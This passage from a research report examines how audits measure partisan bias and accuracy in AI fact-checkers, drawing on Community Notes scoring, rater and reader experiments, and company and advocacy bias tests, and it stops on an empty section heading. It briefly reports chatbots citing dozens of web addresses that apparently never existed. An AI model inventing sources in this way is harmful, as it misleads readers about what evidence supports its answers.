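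An audit also has to count the bots' errors separately for each party. Checking a random sample of flagged posts takes little work and is a good place to start. In the example, flags on A's posts were right 85% of the time if the bot treated the parties equally and 53% if it treated A worse, and 50 flagged posts would usually be enough to tell these apart. Detecting smaller biases takes far more data. To have a good chance of detecting that a bot wrongly flags 15% of one party's true posts and 10% of the other's, an auditor needs roughly 700 true posts from each party, far more than the 188 posts that the hired fact-checkers rated.

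PolitiFact's archive holds too few true claims to help compare verdicts by party. *Request a Note* (2025), a study of how X users ask for Community Notes, found that only 49 of 1,320 rulings from July 2024 to June 2025 were "true" or "mostly true", counting both parties together.

Community Notes has a similar gap, because X never displays notes saying that a post is accurate. Auditors can therefore use displayed notes to find false posts that a bot called true, but not accurate posts that it called false. Users do write notes saying that a post is accurate. Wack and Warren found 2,981 on the posts in their study, and 60.6% of the ratings on these notes were "helpful", compared with 50.0% for notes calling a post misleading. A filter in X's scoring code stops them from being displayed. The code and the ratings are public, so auditors could run the code without this filter and find accurate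 posts that users from both sides had vouched for.

Community Notes may be shrinking. Indicator describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who compared Community Notes activity in the three months after Grok's launch on X with the trend from the three months before. The numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below that trend. If people are asking Grok instead of writing and rating notes, auditors are losing one of the few references that supporters of both parties help produce.

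## Trials with raters and readers

How much a correct fact-check helps, or a wrong one harms, depends on whether readers believe it. Comparing a model's verdicts with reference verdicts doesn't measure this, so some researchers have shown the verdicts to people. Some asked whether people with opposing politics find a model's fact-checks helpful, and others measured whether the fact-checks change what people believe.

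### How Community Notes scores a note

X needs to know which Community Notes raters usually disagree, but it doesn't ask them about their politics. Its software infers their viewpoints from how they have rated other notes. A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". *Understanding Birdwatch*, an explainer that uses the system's original name, gives the formula for predicting each rating:

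predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is how lenient this rater is.
- i_n is how helpful the note is, beyond what the other terms explain.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note.

The software looks for the values that best fit all the ratings. In practice, raters with a negative f_u usually lean left and those with a positive f_u usually lean right. X displays the note if i_n is above a set threshold.

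Suppose μ is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1. If every left-leaning rater calls a note helpful and every right-leaning rater calls it unhelpful, a note viewpoint of −0.5 explains all the ratings, and i_n is 0. It is still 0 if 90 of 100 raters lean left, even though the note would win a simple vote by 90 to 10. If ratings average 0.9 on both sides, viewpoint explains nothing and i_n is 0.4.

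The software also pulls i_n towards zero, and this matters most for notes with few ratings. A simplified version of the calculation is:

i_n = n × d / (n + λ)

Here n is the number of ratings, d is the average amount by which they exceed the prediction, and λ is the strength of the pull. If d is 0.4 and λ is 10, a note with 22 ratings scores 0.28 and one with 51 scores 0.33, although raters liked both equally.

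### A field trial of an automated writer

Li and Bakker tested their automated note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched the web and X for evidence about posts that users had flagged, and GPT-5 mini decided whether a note was needed and, if so, wrote it. They instructed the system to use sources from across the political spectrum. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, each labelled as AI-written. They compared these notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

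This table shows the average share of ratings that were "helpful" or "not helpful":

| Raters' viewpoint | Automated notes: helpful | Human notes: helpful | Automated notes: not helpful | Human notes: not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% | 18.0% | 28.7% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 7.6% | 18.4% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 28.6% |

Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the automated notes better on average, but the advantage was smallest among right-leaning raters. After Li and Bakker adjusted for differences between individual raters and notes, the advantage on a scale from 0 to 1 was about 0.10 for neutral and left-leaning raters, and 0.01 for right-leaning raters.

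Li and Bakker also fitted a model that treats viewpoint as a continuous scale:

advantage of automated notes = 0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

The advantage over human notes falls to zero at a viewpoint of about +0.55 on the right and −1 on the left. Raters count as right-leaning from +0.15, so this statistical model predicts that those well to the right prefer human notes. These points are approximate because they depend on the shape of the curve the researchers chose. Still, "more helpful across the political spectrum" describes the group averages better than strongly right-wing raters.

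X displayed 13.07% of the automated notes and 18.02% of the human ones, which seems to contradict the ratings, but Li and Bakker caution against comparing these rates directly. X let the automated writer see a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note at once. On posts with both kinds, 66% of the human notes came first. The typical automated note received 22 ratings and the typical human note 51, so the pull towards zero lowered the automated notes' scores more. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, the display rates were almost equal, at 27.9% for automated notes and 27.0% for human ones.

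The comparison is fairer when the scores include only people who rated every note on a post. Among these raters, automated notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. When the same person rated an automated and a human note on the same post, the two ratings tied in 71.0% of comparisons. The automated note was rated higher in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%. Automated notes therefore seem at least as acceptable to raters as human ones.

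Raters could also tag a note with reasons for their rating. They praised the sources in automated notes more often than those in human notes (58.2% against 51.2%), and called automated notes argumentative or biased less often (15.4% against 22.3%). But among ratings below "helpful", they tagged automated notes as incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% against 22.6%, a difference that could be chance). The automated notes' advantage seems to come from tone and sourcing, and there is no sign that raters thought them more accurate.

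Raters were also more likely to say that an automated note wasn't needed (36.6% against 25.7%). The automated writer sometimes treated jokes, satire or personal opinions as factual claims and corrected them. It had already skipped about 36% of the posts it retrieved, mostly because it classified them as unlikely to mislead. Nobody rated those decisions, so the trial can't show how many of the skipped posts were false.

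### Seven months of automated notes

R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reached a more favourable conclusion in its study of all the automated writers. X displayed 18.0% of their notes between September 2025 and March 2026, compared with 8.9% of human notes. R Street Institute also calculated a "verdict success rate", which leaves out notes that X never finally rated:

verdict success rate = notes rated helpful / (notes rated helpful + notes rated not helpful)

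The rate was 88.8% for automated notes and 68.5% for human ones. These figures imply that only about 20% of the automated notes and 13% of the human ones received a final rating. The rest include notes that too few people rated and notes that X's software blocked because their support came mainly from one side. The measure therefore leaves out many of the notes that divided people most, which matter a great deal to an audit of partisan bias.

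Automated writers also work on posts that many users have already flagged, while people can write notes on any post. In the trial by Li and Bakker, X displayed 18.02% of the human notes on flagged posts, about twice the R Street Institute's figure for human notes in general. The choice of posts could therefore explain much of the automated writers' apparent lead.

R Street Institute uses its results to argue against European-style rules on content moderation and for keeping the American law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. Its counts come from public data, so this advocacy is no reason to doubt them. But the counts don't show that automated notes are more accurate, and even a fair comparison of display rates would measure only raters' approval.

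### Why approval from both sides isn't proof of truth

Community Notes can display a false note if people on both sides share the mistake. For example, a note saying that chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, with a few respectable-looking links, could win approval from both Democrats and Republicans because the belief has nothing to do with American party politics.

The system can also hide a true note because one side dislikes it. A party's supporters may reject a correct note that their leader lied, however good the evidence is. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which the scoring system suppressed a substantial share of the notes that were actually helpful. The results were highly sensitive to how raters behaved. Because the raters and notes were simulated, the study shows how the system can fail but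 not how often it does.

Raters catch some errors. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an automated note that wrongly dated an MSNBC video of an October 2025 "No Kings" protest in Boston to 2017. Raters never approved the note, but people spread screenshots of the draft, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post he later deleted. Raters also blocked an automated note that called Donald Trump a "private citizen" while he was president.

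An auditor who looked only at displayed notes would count the Boston case as a success, even though the draft misled people. Displayed notes also can't show how both sides would react to a verdict of "accurate", because X never displays notes that confirm a post. Approval is useful evidence that people will listen to a checker, but the auditor has to test separately whether the checker is right.

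### The first large test of readers' beliefs

DeVerna and colleagues ran the headline experiment mentioned earlier with 2,159 Americans and ChatGPT 3.5, and published it in *PNAS* in 2024. Participants saw 40 political headlines. Half were true, and equal numbers favoured each party. Some participants saw no fact-checks, some saw ChatGPT's, some could choose whether to see ChatGPT's, and some saw fact-checks written by people. One set of participants said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it.

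ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the true ones, calling three true and four false and giving unsure answers on 13. The researchers measured discernment:

discernment = share of true headlines believed − share of false headlines believed

Human fact-checks raised readers' discernment between true and false headlines by 18 points. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points among people who had to read them, though the drop could have been due to chance. Belief in true headlines fell by 12.75 points when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9.12 points when it gave an uncertain verdict.

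The results for wrong labels rest on only four headlines, and those for unsure answers about false headlines on only two. The model also had no web search and is long out of date. The comparison with human fact-checks probably reflects differences in accuracy more than who wrote them, because ChatGPT confirmed so few of the true headlines. The experiment is therefore a weak guide to how people respond to current systems, but it showed early on that a model can spot most falsehoods and still not help its readers.

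### Chatbots with a political slant

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) gave people live chatbots with web search. The researchers built a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checker from GPT-5.1 and told each to reflect its side's principles. They restricted each one's searches to outlets that shared its leaning, such as the *Guardian* and MSNBC for the left and Fox News and Breitbart for the right. Both also had to cite fact-checking sites where possible.

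The 705 participants rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about each one, then rated it again. In study 1, 412 people used both chatbots for four headlines each. In study 2, 293 people chose one for all eight. The average changes in trust were:

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
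| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, it swayed participants about as much as a correct verdict did. Participants could see its sources and ask as many questions as they liked, but this didn't protect them from its mistakes. They were somewhat more resistant when it called a false headline true.

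The chatbots were usually right, which limited the damage. The left-leaning one labelled 88% to 91% of headlines correctly and the right-leaning one 80% to 91%, depending on the study and whether the headlines were true or false. Requiring fact-checking sites probably helped, since many of the headlines came from them.

Participants' political distance from the chatbot made surprisingly little difference. A correct "true" verdict on a headline far from a participant's politics raised trust less if the chatbot also seemed politically distant. This effect was small, and the researchers found nothing similar for false headlines.

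When participants could choose, though, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. People will listen to a fact-checker from the other side if it is assigned to them, but most won't pick it themselves. An experiment that assigns the chatbot may therefore overstate how many people such a fact-checker would reach.

The study has no group that simply rated the headlines twice, so some of the change may come from repeating the question or from participants guessing what the researchers wanted. The headlines the chatbots got wrong may also have been unusually ambiguous, so the figures for wrong verdicts are less certain than they would be if the errors had been randomly assigned.

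The label "Unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines in both studies, whereas unsure answers from ChatGPT had raised belief in them. The wording may explain the difference. ChatGPT often began with phrases like "It is possible that", which could encourage belief, while "Unverifiable" on its own may sound like a warning.

### When readers know that the checker is Grok

Renault and colleagues ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, using fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity. The fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. For comparison, Glauser describes a study of more than 14,000 Americans in which professional fact-checkers' warning labels cut belief in false headlines by nearly 28%.

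Democrats and Republicans responded differently when the researchers told them that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when told it came from Perplexity. He, Horne and Nevo found a small effect of political distance, but their experiment varied the news outlets listed with an unfamiliar chatbot. Grok is famous and Musk is a political figure, so people may already have decided whether to trust the bot.

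Two other experiments fit this explanation. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Attacks on the chatbot's political neutrality made it less persuasive. A 2025 post on USAPP, a London School of Economics blog about American politics, describes an experiment in which fact-check labels reduced Republicans' engagement with false posts, and labels attributed to AI reduced it most. Republicans apparently don't object to AI fact-checks as such. The reputation of a particular checker may matter more, and it can change even if the checker's accuracy doesn't.

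A test that hides Grok's name can't predict how people will respond to its answers on X. Auditors need to test the verdicts with and without the name, because the difference in responses shows how much Grok's reputation affects them.

### Giving errors different weights

Plain accuracy counts every error equally, even though some errors affect readers more than others. In study 1 by He, Horne and Nevo, replacing a correct "true" with a wrong "false" changed the effect on trust from +0.93 to −0.96, a loss of 1.89 points. Replacing a correct "false" with a wrong "true" changed it from −0.78 to +0.45, a loss of 1.23 points. By this measure, wrongly rejecting a true claim did about 1.5 times as much harm as wrongly accepting a false one in study 1, and nearly twice as much in study 2.

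To compare checkers on this basis, an auditor can average how far they move readers towards the truth:

average benefit = Σ (share of claims with each outcome × movement towards the truth)

Suppose two checkers each judge 100 true and 100 false claims and are right 80% of the time. One makes all 40 of its errors by calling true claims false, and the other makes all 40 by calling false claims true. Using the figures from study 1, the average benefit is 0.48 points for the first checker and 0.61 for the second. Several of the models in earlier tests were closer to the first checker, in that they were much better at recognising false claims than true ones.

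Abstentions also need weights. If the checker that rejects true claims answered "unverifiable" in those 40 cases instead, its average benefit would rise from 0.48 to 0.54. Those answers would still lower trust in true claims, so scoring them as harmless would overstate the checker's benefit. In study 2, however, "unverifiable" slightly raised trust in true headlines, so an auditor shouldn't assume that one study's weights apply to another chatbot or another wording of the answer.

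These weights measure how much trust changes but not how much the changes matter. Wrongly accepting a claim that a fake cancer cure works could be far worse than wrongly rejecting a true story about a senator's schedule, so the auditor also has to consider the possible harm and how many people will see the verdict. Those are partly value judgements, so the auditor should publish the unweighted error rates beside the weighted ones to let readers apply their own weights.

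The weights may also differ by party. If one party's supporters trust a bot more, they will gain more from its correct verdicts and lose more from its mistakes. The same error rate can then harm one party more than the other. To measure this, auditors have to show people wrong and inconclusive verdicts as well as correct ones, and tell them afterwards which headlines were true, as He, Horne and Nevo did.

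## Audits published by advocacy groups, companies and governments

Most of the studies described so far come from universities. Companies, advocacy groups and governments also test chatbots' political answers, and many of them have something to gain from the result. To judge their results, a reader needs to know who chose the questions, who decided which answers were right, whether graders could see which model wrote each answer, and whether outsiders can repeat the test.

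### How 90% of election answers failed

Forum AI, a startup run by Campbell Brown, a former head of news partnerships at Meta, published *Introducing NewsBench* in May 2026. The company reported putting 3,136 prompts about politics and other news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and grading 12,542 answers. It warned that an answer about the 2026 midterms had a 90% chance of being "flawed in some material way".

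An answer counted as flawed if it contained a factual error, clearly favored one side, or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, nearly 36% of the election answers contained at least one factual error. Another 54% must have been flawed only because of bias or sources.

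Combining several checks produces a high figure even when each check has a modest failure rate. If the checks fail independently at rates a, b and c:

combined failure rate = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)

Across all topics, about 30% of answers had a factual error, almost 25% failed on neutrality and about 15% cited state-controlled media. If these failures were independent, 1 − 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.85 = 55% of answers would have at least one. Even if no answer had more than one, the total would be only 70%. So either election answers did much worse than others on bias or sources, or Forum AI applied a broader test of sources to them. Bloomberg's report refers to failures of "source selection", which might include citing shops, consultancies and other commercial sites, as over 45% of all answers did. Forum AI's announcement doesn't give separate election rates for bias and sources, so readers can't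 tell which explanation is right.

Counting answers with "at least one" error also penalises long answers. If an answer makes 20 factual statements and each has a 98% chance of being right, it has a 33% chance of containing an error. A checker that returns only "true" or "false" has one chance to be wrong. This helps to explain why researchers at Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, got such a different result in February 2026. They asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's news, and many of the chatbots were over 90% accurate. (They did much worse when a question's premise was slightly wrong, which is a more worrying result for a fact-checker.)

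Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter by one of Forum AI's experts, soon dropped this distinction in its headline, which said the tools are "wrong 90% of the time". The newsletter also cites the think tank Demos, which asked AI services about three Scottish constituencies and found misinformation in 34% of the responses.

Other audits of election answers used narrower criteria. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), the Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for a nonprofit, using voters' questions about how to vote. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes how NewsGuard checked 168 chatbot answers for citations of partisan websites that resemble local newspapers. NewsGuard sells source labels, so it benefits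 when chatbots cite sources badly.

| Audit | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, election questions | An error, a partisan lean or a bad source | 90% |
| NewsGuard, election questions | Citing a partisan site that looks like a local newspaper | 48.2% |
| Forum AI, election questions | At least one factual error | 36% |
| Dewey Square Group, voting logistics | Outdated or inaccurate information | 13.9% |
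| Dewey Square Group, voting logistics | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |

The last row is probably the most useful to a voter, because an answer that makes someone miss a registration deadline does more harm than one that cites a Chinese state newspaper for a correct fact.

### Forum AI's graders

Forum AI's standard came from a bipartisan group that included former Cabinet officials, economists, journalists and national security veterans. According to *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts*, the company interviewed experts about how they judge an answer, turned this into written criteria, and had them try the criteria on real answers. It then adjusted AI judges to follow the experts' reasoning as well as their labels. The AI judges agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time.

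That is respectable for difficult political questions, but mistakes add up when an answer has to pass three checks. Suppose a judge wrongly failed a flawless answer 14% of the time on each check. Then 1 − 0.86³ = 36% of flawless answers would fail at least one. The real effect is probably smaller, since some of the judges' mistakes will have been passing answers that should have failed.

Forum AI doesn't say in its announcement whether the judges could see which chatbot had written an answer. It calls the technology proprietary, so outsiders can't rerun the grading. Anthropic responded by asking to review the data. Forum AI's business is evaluating models, so it has a reason to show that they need outside evaluation.

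Its figures on political direction also need careful reading. On election prompts, all of Claude's one-sided answers leaned left, as did 92% of ChatGPT's and 90% of Gemini's, while 76% of Grok's leaned right. These are shares of each chatbot's one-sided answers, so they don't show how often it gave one, and a chatbot whose only one-sided answer leaned left would score 100%.

In a more informative pair of prompts, Forum AI gave the chatbots the statements that voter ID laws "protect democracy" and "threaten democracy". ChatGPT agreed with whichever statement it was given, and Grok took the right-wing position both times. Claude and Gemini discussed both statements without taking a side. Because the question is contested, the pair tests even-handedness rather than accuracy.

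### Just Facts and falsehoods from each side

Just Facts, an American research institute, measured the accuracy of paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude. Its president, James Agresti, reported the results in *Artificial Ignorance*, published by Issues & Insights in August 2026. The institute gave the chatbots 100 multiple-choice questions designed to draw out falsehoods that it associates with the left or the right. One asked whether inflation-adjusted government funding per college student had risen since 2000. It had risen by 31%, although Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders, leaving out federal money, had claimed that it fell. Another asked whether the United States spends more per school pupil than any other nation, as Trump has said. The United States ranked fifth among 36 developed countries.

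Agresti published percentages, and together with the total of 74 wrong answers they fit a split of 67 questions about the left's falsehoods and 33 about the right's. The wrong answers in this table follow from that split:

| Chatbot | Right's falsehoods: correct | Wrong answers (of 33) | Left's falsehoods: correct | Wrong answers (of 67) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 94% | 2 | 75% | 17 |
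| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 3 | 76% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 3 | 81% | 13 |
| Grok 4.3 | 73% | 9 | 84% | 11 |

Agresti writes that every chatbot except Grok gave more falsehoods from the left than from the right. Grok also gave a larger number from the left, but its error rate was higher on the right's falsehoods because there were half as many questions about them.

Only ChatGPT's gap was statistically significant, and it probably wouldn't remain so after a correction for testing four chatbots. The questions about the left's falsehoods may also have been harder. Like the conservative counts of PolitiFact rulings, the result depends on the choice of claims. But all four chatbots answered the same questions, so harder questions alone wouldn't easily explain why Grok showed the opposite pattern from the others. The study is therefore better evidence that Grok differs from the other three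 than that those three lean left.

Just Facts handled some things well. It wrote down its plan before asking any questions, used new accounts so that the chatbots couldn't adapt to a known user, and published the questions, answers and documentation so that anyone can repeat the test. Multiple-choice questions also leave little room for a grader's bias once the answer key is fixed.

The answer key is more open to dispute. One question asked whether the total death rate in the main Pfizer and Moderna vaccine trials was higher among people who took the vaccine or the placebo. Claude answered "Vaccine", which Just Facts called a falsehood from the right. Just Facts counted "About the same" as correct because the difference was not statistically significant. That is the better reading of the evidence, but the recorded rate was 13% higher in the vaccine group, so Claude's answer was literally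 true but misleading. Reasonable graders could disagree about whether to mark it true or false.

The chatbots may also have found some of the answers already published online, since many of the questions came from Just Facts' own online material and both Claude and Grok cited the institute as a source. Of the answers, 81.5% were correct, but Just Facts judged only 46% of the 419 cited sources to be real and valid, and 86 of the web addresses had apparently never existed. A correct answer from these chatbots was therefore poor evidence that the cited links supported it.

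Just Facts describes its work as publishing documented facts about public policy, and Agresti doesn't state its political position in the study. He published in a right-leaning opinion outlet that mentions "being targeted by the left" when it asks for donations. Just Facts chose the questions and also the reviewers, asking five people with doctorates to review the study. Four replied, all favourably. One of them, the economist Henrique Schneider, wrote that the left-wing bias of most language models "is real". A sceptical reviewer might have challenged the vaccine question or the uneven split, though the favourable reviews don't make the results wrong.

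### The companies' own tests of neutrality

Brown complains that the model companies are "essentially grading their own homework", and this is almost literally true of the two best-known company tests of political bias.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, each worded in five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 grades the answers from 0 to 1, where lower is better, for five kinds of behaviour:

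- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side where several legitimate viewpoints exist
- refusing to discuss a political question without a good reason

Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, points out that OpenAI never really defines bias and instead scores specific behaviours. The older models GPT-4o and o3 had worst-case scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. Strongly worded liberal questions made the models' answers more biased than conservative ones did.

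OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, though. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. OpenAI published sample questions and a shortened version of the grader's instructions, which aren't enough to rerun the test. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) still referred to this evaluation and gave no new scores.

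Anthropic's test is easier to repeat because the company released the prompts and grading instructions. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts, such as requests for persuasive essays on opposite sides of a policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades each pair of responses on whether one is better or the two are similarly helpful. Under the scoring rule in Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a pair counts as even-handed if the grader assigns "similarly helpful" a probability above 50%.

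Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic ran its own models with standing instructions to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. It acknowledges that such instructions can affect the scores, so the gap between Claude and GPT-5 may be due more to the set-up than to the models.

Sonnet 4.5 was also grading its own answers. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two graders agreed on 92% of pairs. The kappa was only 0.55, because chance alone would produce about 82% agreement. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* traces some of the disagreement to pairs in which one answer sounded neutral but avoided the request. GPT-5 sometimes passed these pairs when Sonnet 4.5 failed them.

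Newer Claude models score about the same. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms* reports 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026. Scores this close to 100% make it hard to tell leading models apart on this test.

Neither company's test measures how often a model is right about a factual claim. Anthropic tells its grader to consider accuracy when comparing explanations, but the grader only decides whether one response is better than the other, so two equally inaccurate responses can pass. A model could misjudge 40% of each party's claims and still get a perfect score if its explanations were equally thorough. It could also fail despite being right about everything, if it wrote a detailed defence of a well-supported position and a thin defence of the unsupported opposite.

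OpenAI's test penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", which avoids rewarding false balance on settled claims. But this depends on OpenAI's own judgement of which claims are settled, which it made when it wrote the reference answers. OpenAI also left web search out of the test, so the scores don't measure any skew in the sources that ChatGPT finds.

These tests of even-handedness are useful for chatbots that discuss politics, because a chatbot can be unfair by sneering or refusing to answer even if every fact it states is right. They can't replace error rates, though. Claude models score about 95% for even-handedness, but Forum AI found factual errors in 41% of Claude's answers.

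### Federal rules for neutral AI

The US government has made neutrality a condition of selling language models to its agencies. An executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", set the policy, and the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December as memorandum M-26-04. Andy Hall, a Stanford political economist, summarises its two principles in Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*. Models should be truth-seeking, which means prioritising historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and ideologically neutral, which means being nonpartisan tools that don't encode ideological judgments. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

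It is less clear what evidence would satisfy an agency. Before the guidance appeared, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that companies didn't know how to comply with the order. Shortly before the March deadline, Hall wrote that agencies still had "no established playbook" for evaluating bias and accuracy. A company could submit its even-handedness scores as evidence of neutrality, but they would show almost nothing about truth-seeking. To assess that, an agency would need error rates on claims with well-established answers.

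There is a reasonable case for such rules. A government that buys a chatbot has to specify what it wants, and a model that slants its answers could distort the work of every office that uses it. A large customer can also demand evidence that companies wouldn't otherwise publish. Political pressure already seems to affect what companies release. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was highlighting its neutrality as the Trump administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI". Hall argues that concern about ideological bias "cuts across the political spectrum", and that government should set ground rules.

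The objection is that the administration in power then decides what counts as neutral. Suppose a model correctly rates several of the president's claims false. An official could call this truth-seeking or partisan bias, and the company's contract might depend on that judgment. If the company trains one model for all its customers, changing it to please the official would also change the answers everyone else gets. Hall says officials should not judge specific pieces of AI-generated content, because this would lead to the kind of state control of information that the First Amendment is meant to prevent. He prefers independent evaluators, though he advises Forum AI, which wants to be one.

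In early 2026, the administration cut Anthropic out of federal contracts during a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance. According to Hall, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth justified the decision partly by declaring that his department's AI "will not be woke". The episode shows why people worry, since an accusation of bias can easily become part of a quarrel about something else. It doesn't show how agencies apply the memorandum, because the dispute wasn't about a failed test of political bias.

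The objection is weaker against a rule that only requires companies to publish their error rates for each party's claims, because officials wouldn't have to approve individual answers. But someone would still have to supply the reference verdicts, and if a federal agency did, the government would again be deciding what is true.

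## An audit that could justify the role

None of the audits described so far is strong enough to justify letting a model label posts or limit who sees them. But they have different weaknesses, so auditors could combine their best parts into an eight-step audit.

### 1. Sample claims from real requests

Fact-checkers' archives hardly test whether a model can recognise a true claim. Wack and Warren calculated that 8% of 115,952 verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations were "true". At Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions, the share was 73.7%. The shortage of true claims therefore seems to come from how most fact-checkers choose what to check.

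Auditors should instead draw claims at random from the questions people ask. Requests to Grok on X are public, but auditors would need to filter them, because a Claude model classed 24.4% of them as rhetorical or as containing no question. For private chats, the company would have to supply a random sample with personal details removed. If a platform wants to label posts without waiting for a request, the sample should come from all the posts its system would scan, because users mostly ask about posts they already doubt.

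The auditors should then report settled, evolving, contested and vague claims separately, and calculate the main error rates from settled claims only. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) did something similar with existing fact-checking tests, correcting wrong labels and moving ambiguous items into a separate collection.

The audit should also score the verdict separately from the details around it. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, split chatbots' answers to 85 questions about Japanese social media rumours into 1,913 claims. Only a quarter of the claims directly answered the question, and all six models they tested were worse at checking these than the side details. An average over all the claims would hide this difference. Separate scoring also avoids the problem with Forum AI's 90% figure, which counted a wrong answer and a poor source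 as the same kind of failure.

### 2. Get dated verdicts from a politically mixed panel

Using a single outlet's verdicts as the reference builds that outlet's mistakes into the audit. A panel with members from both parties is a practical alternative. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) reports ratings from 1,128 Americans, who judged the accuracy of news articles from the headline and opening lines alone. Facebook supplied the 207 articles, favouring ones its software had flagged as possibly false. Three professional fact-checkers also researched each article, and all three chose the same label for only 49.3% of them.

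The fact-checkers' accuracy ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The average rating from a politically balanced group of 22 laypeople correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.66. This comparison somewhat overstates the laypeople's performance, because averages contain less random error than one person's ratings. Still, it suggests that a balanced panel could provide usable reference verdicts, especially if its members see proper evidence.

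Every panel member should get the same file of evidence, without the speaker's name. In the study by Allen and colleagues, laypeople agreed with the fact-checkers slightly more when they could see who had published an article, so hiding identities may reduce accuracy a little. The loss should be smaller when people have evidence to read, and hiding the speaker makes it harder for them to vote for their own side.

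Each verdict also needs a date. Niwa and colleagues found that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time, so they attached a reference date to every label and gave it to the models. They also set a list of 1,397 acceptable web domains before searching for evidence, and left out two fact-checking sites so that nobody could copy an existing verdict. An American audit could let panel members from each party nominate sources for such a list.

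When their annotators disagreed, Niwa and colleagues let a "supported" or "refuted" label override "not enough information". That makes sense if one person has found a document that the others missed, but it also erases disagreement about whether the document is good enough. The audit should keep every vote, but the votes need careful reading. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) explains that people may disagree because the claim is ambiguous, because they have lasting differences in knowledge or outlook, or because someone was tired that day.

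Experts can also be less reliable than an auditor expects. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had specialists with PhD-level training check claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists got only 60.8% of these right. The reports didn't support four in five of the hidden claims, mostly because the researchers had planted an error, so the result mainly shows how easily experts miss mistakes.

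The specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds of reviewing challenges from AI systems. When a system disagrees with the answer key, it submits its evidence, an auditor decides which is right, and the researchers correct any error in the key before scoring the system. The audit should use hidden tests and allow these challenges, but the auditors should also review a random sample of the verdicts on which the model and the panel agreed. If they review only disagreements, they will miss claims that the model and the panel both got wrong, and the review can never lower the model's score.

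### 3. Test the product people use, and keep testing it

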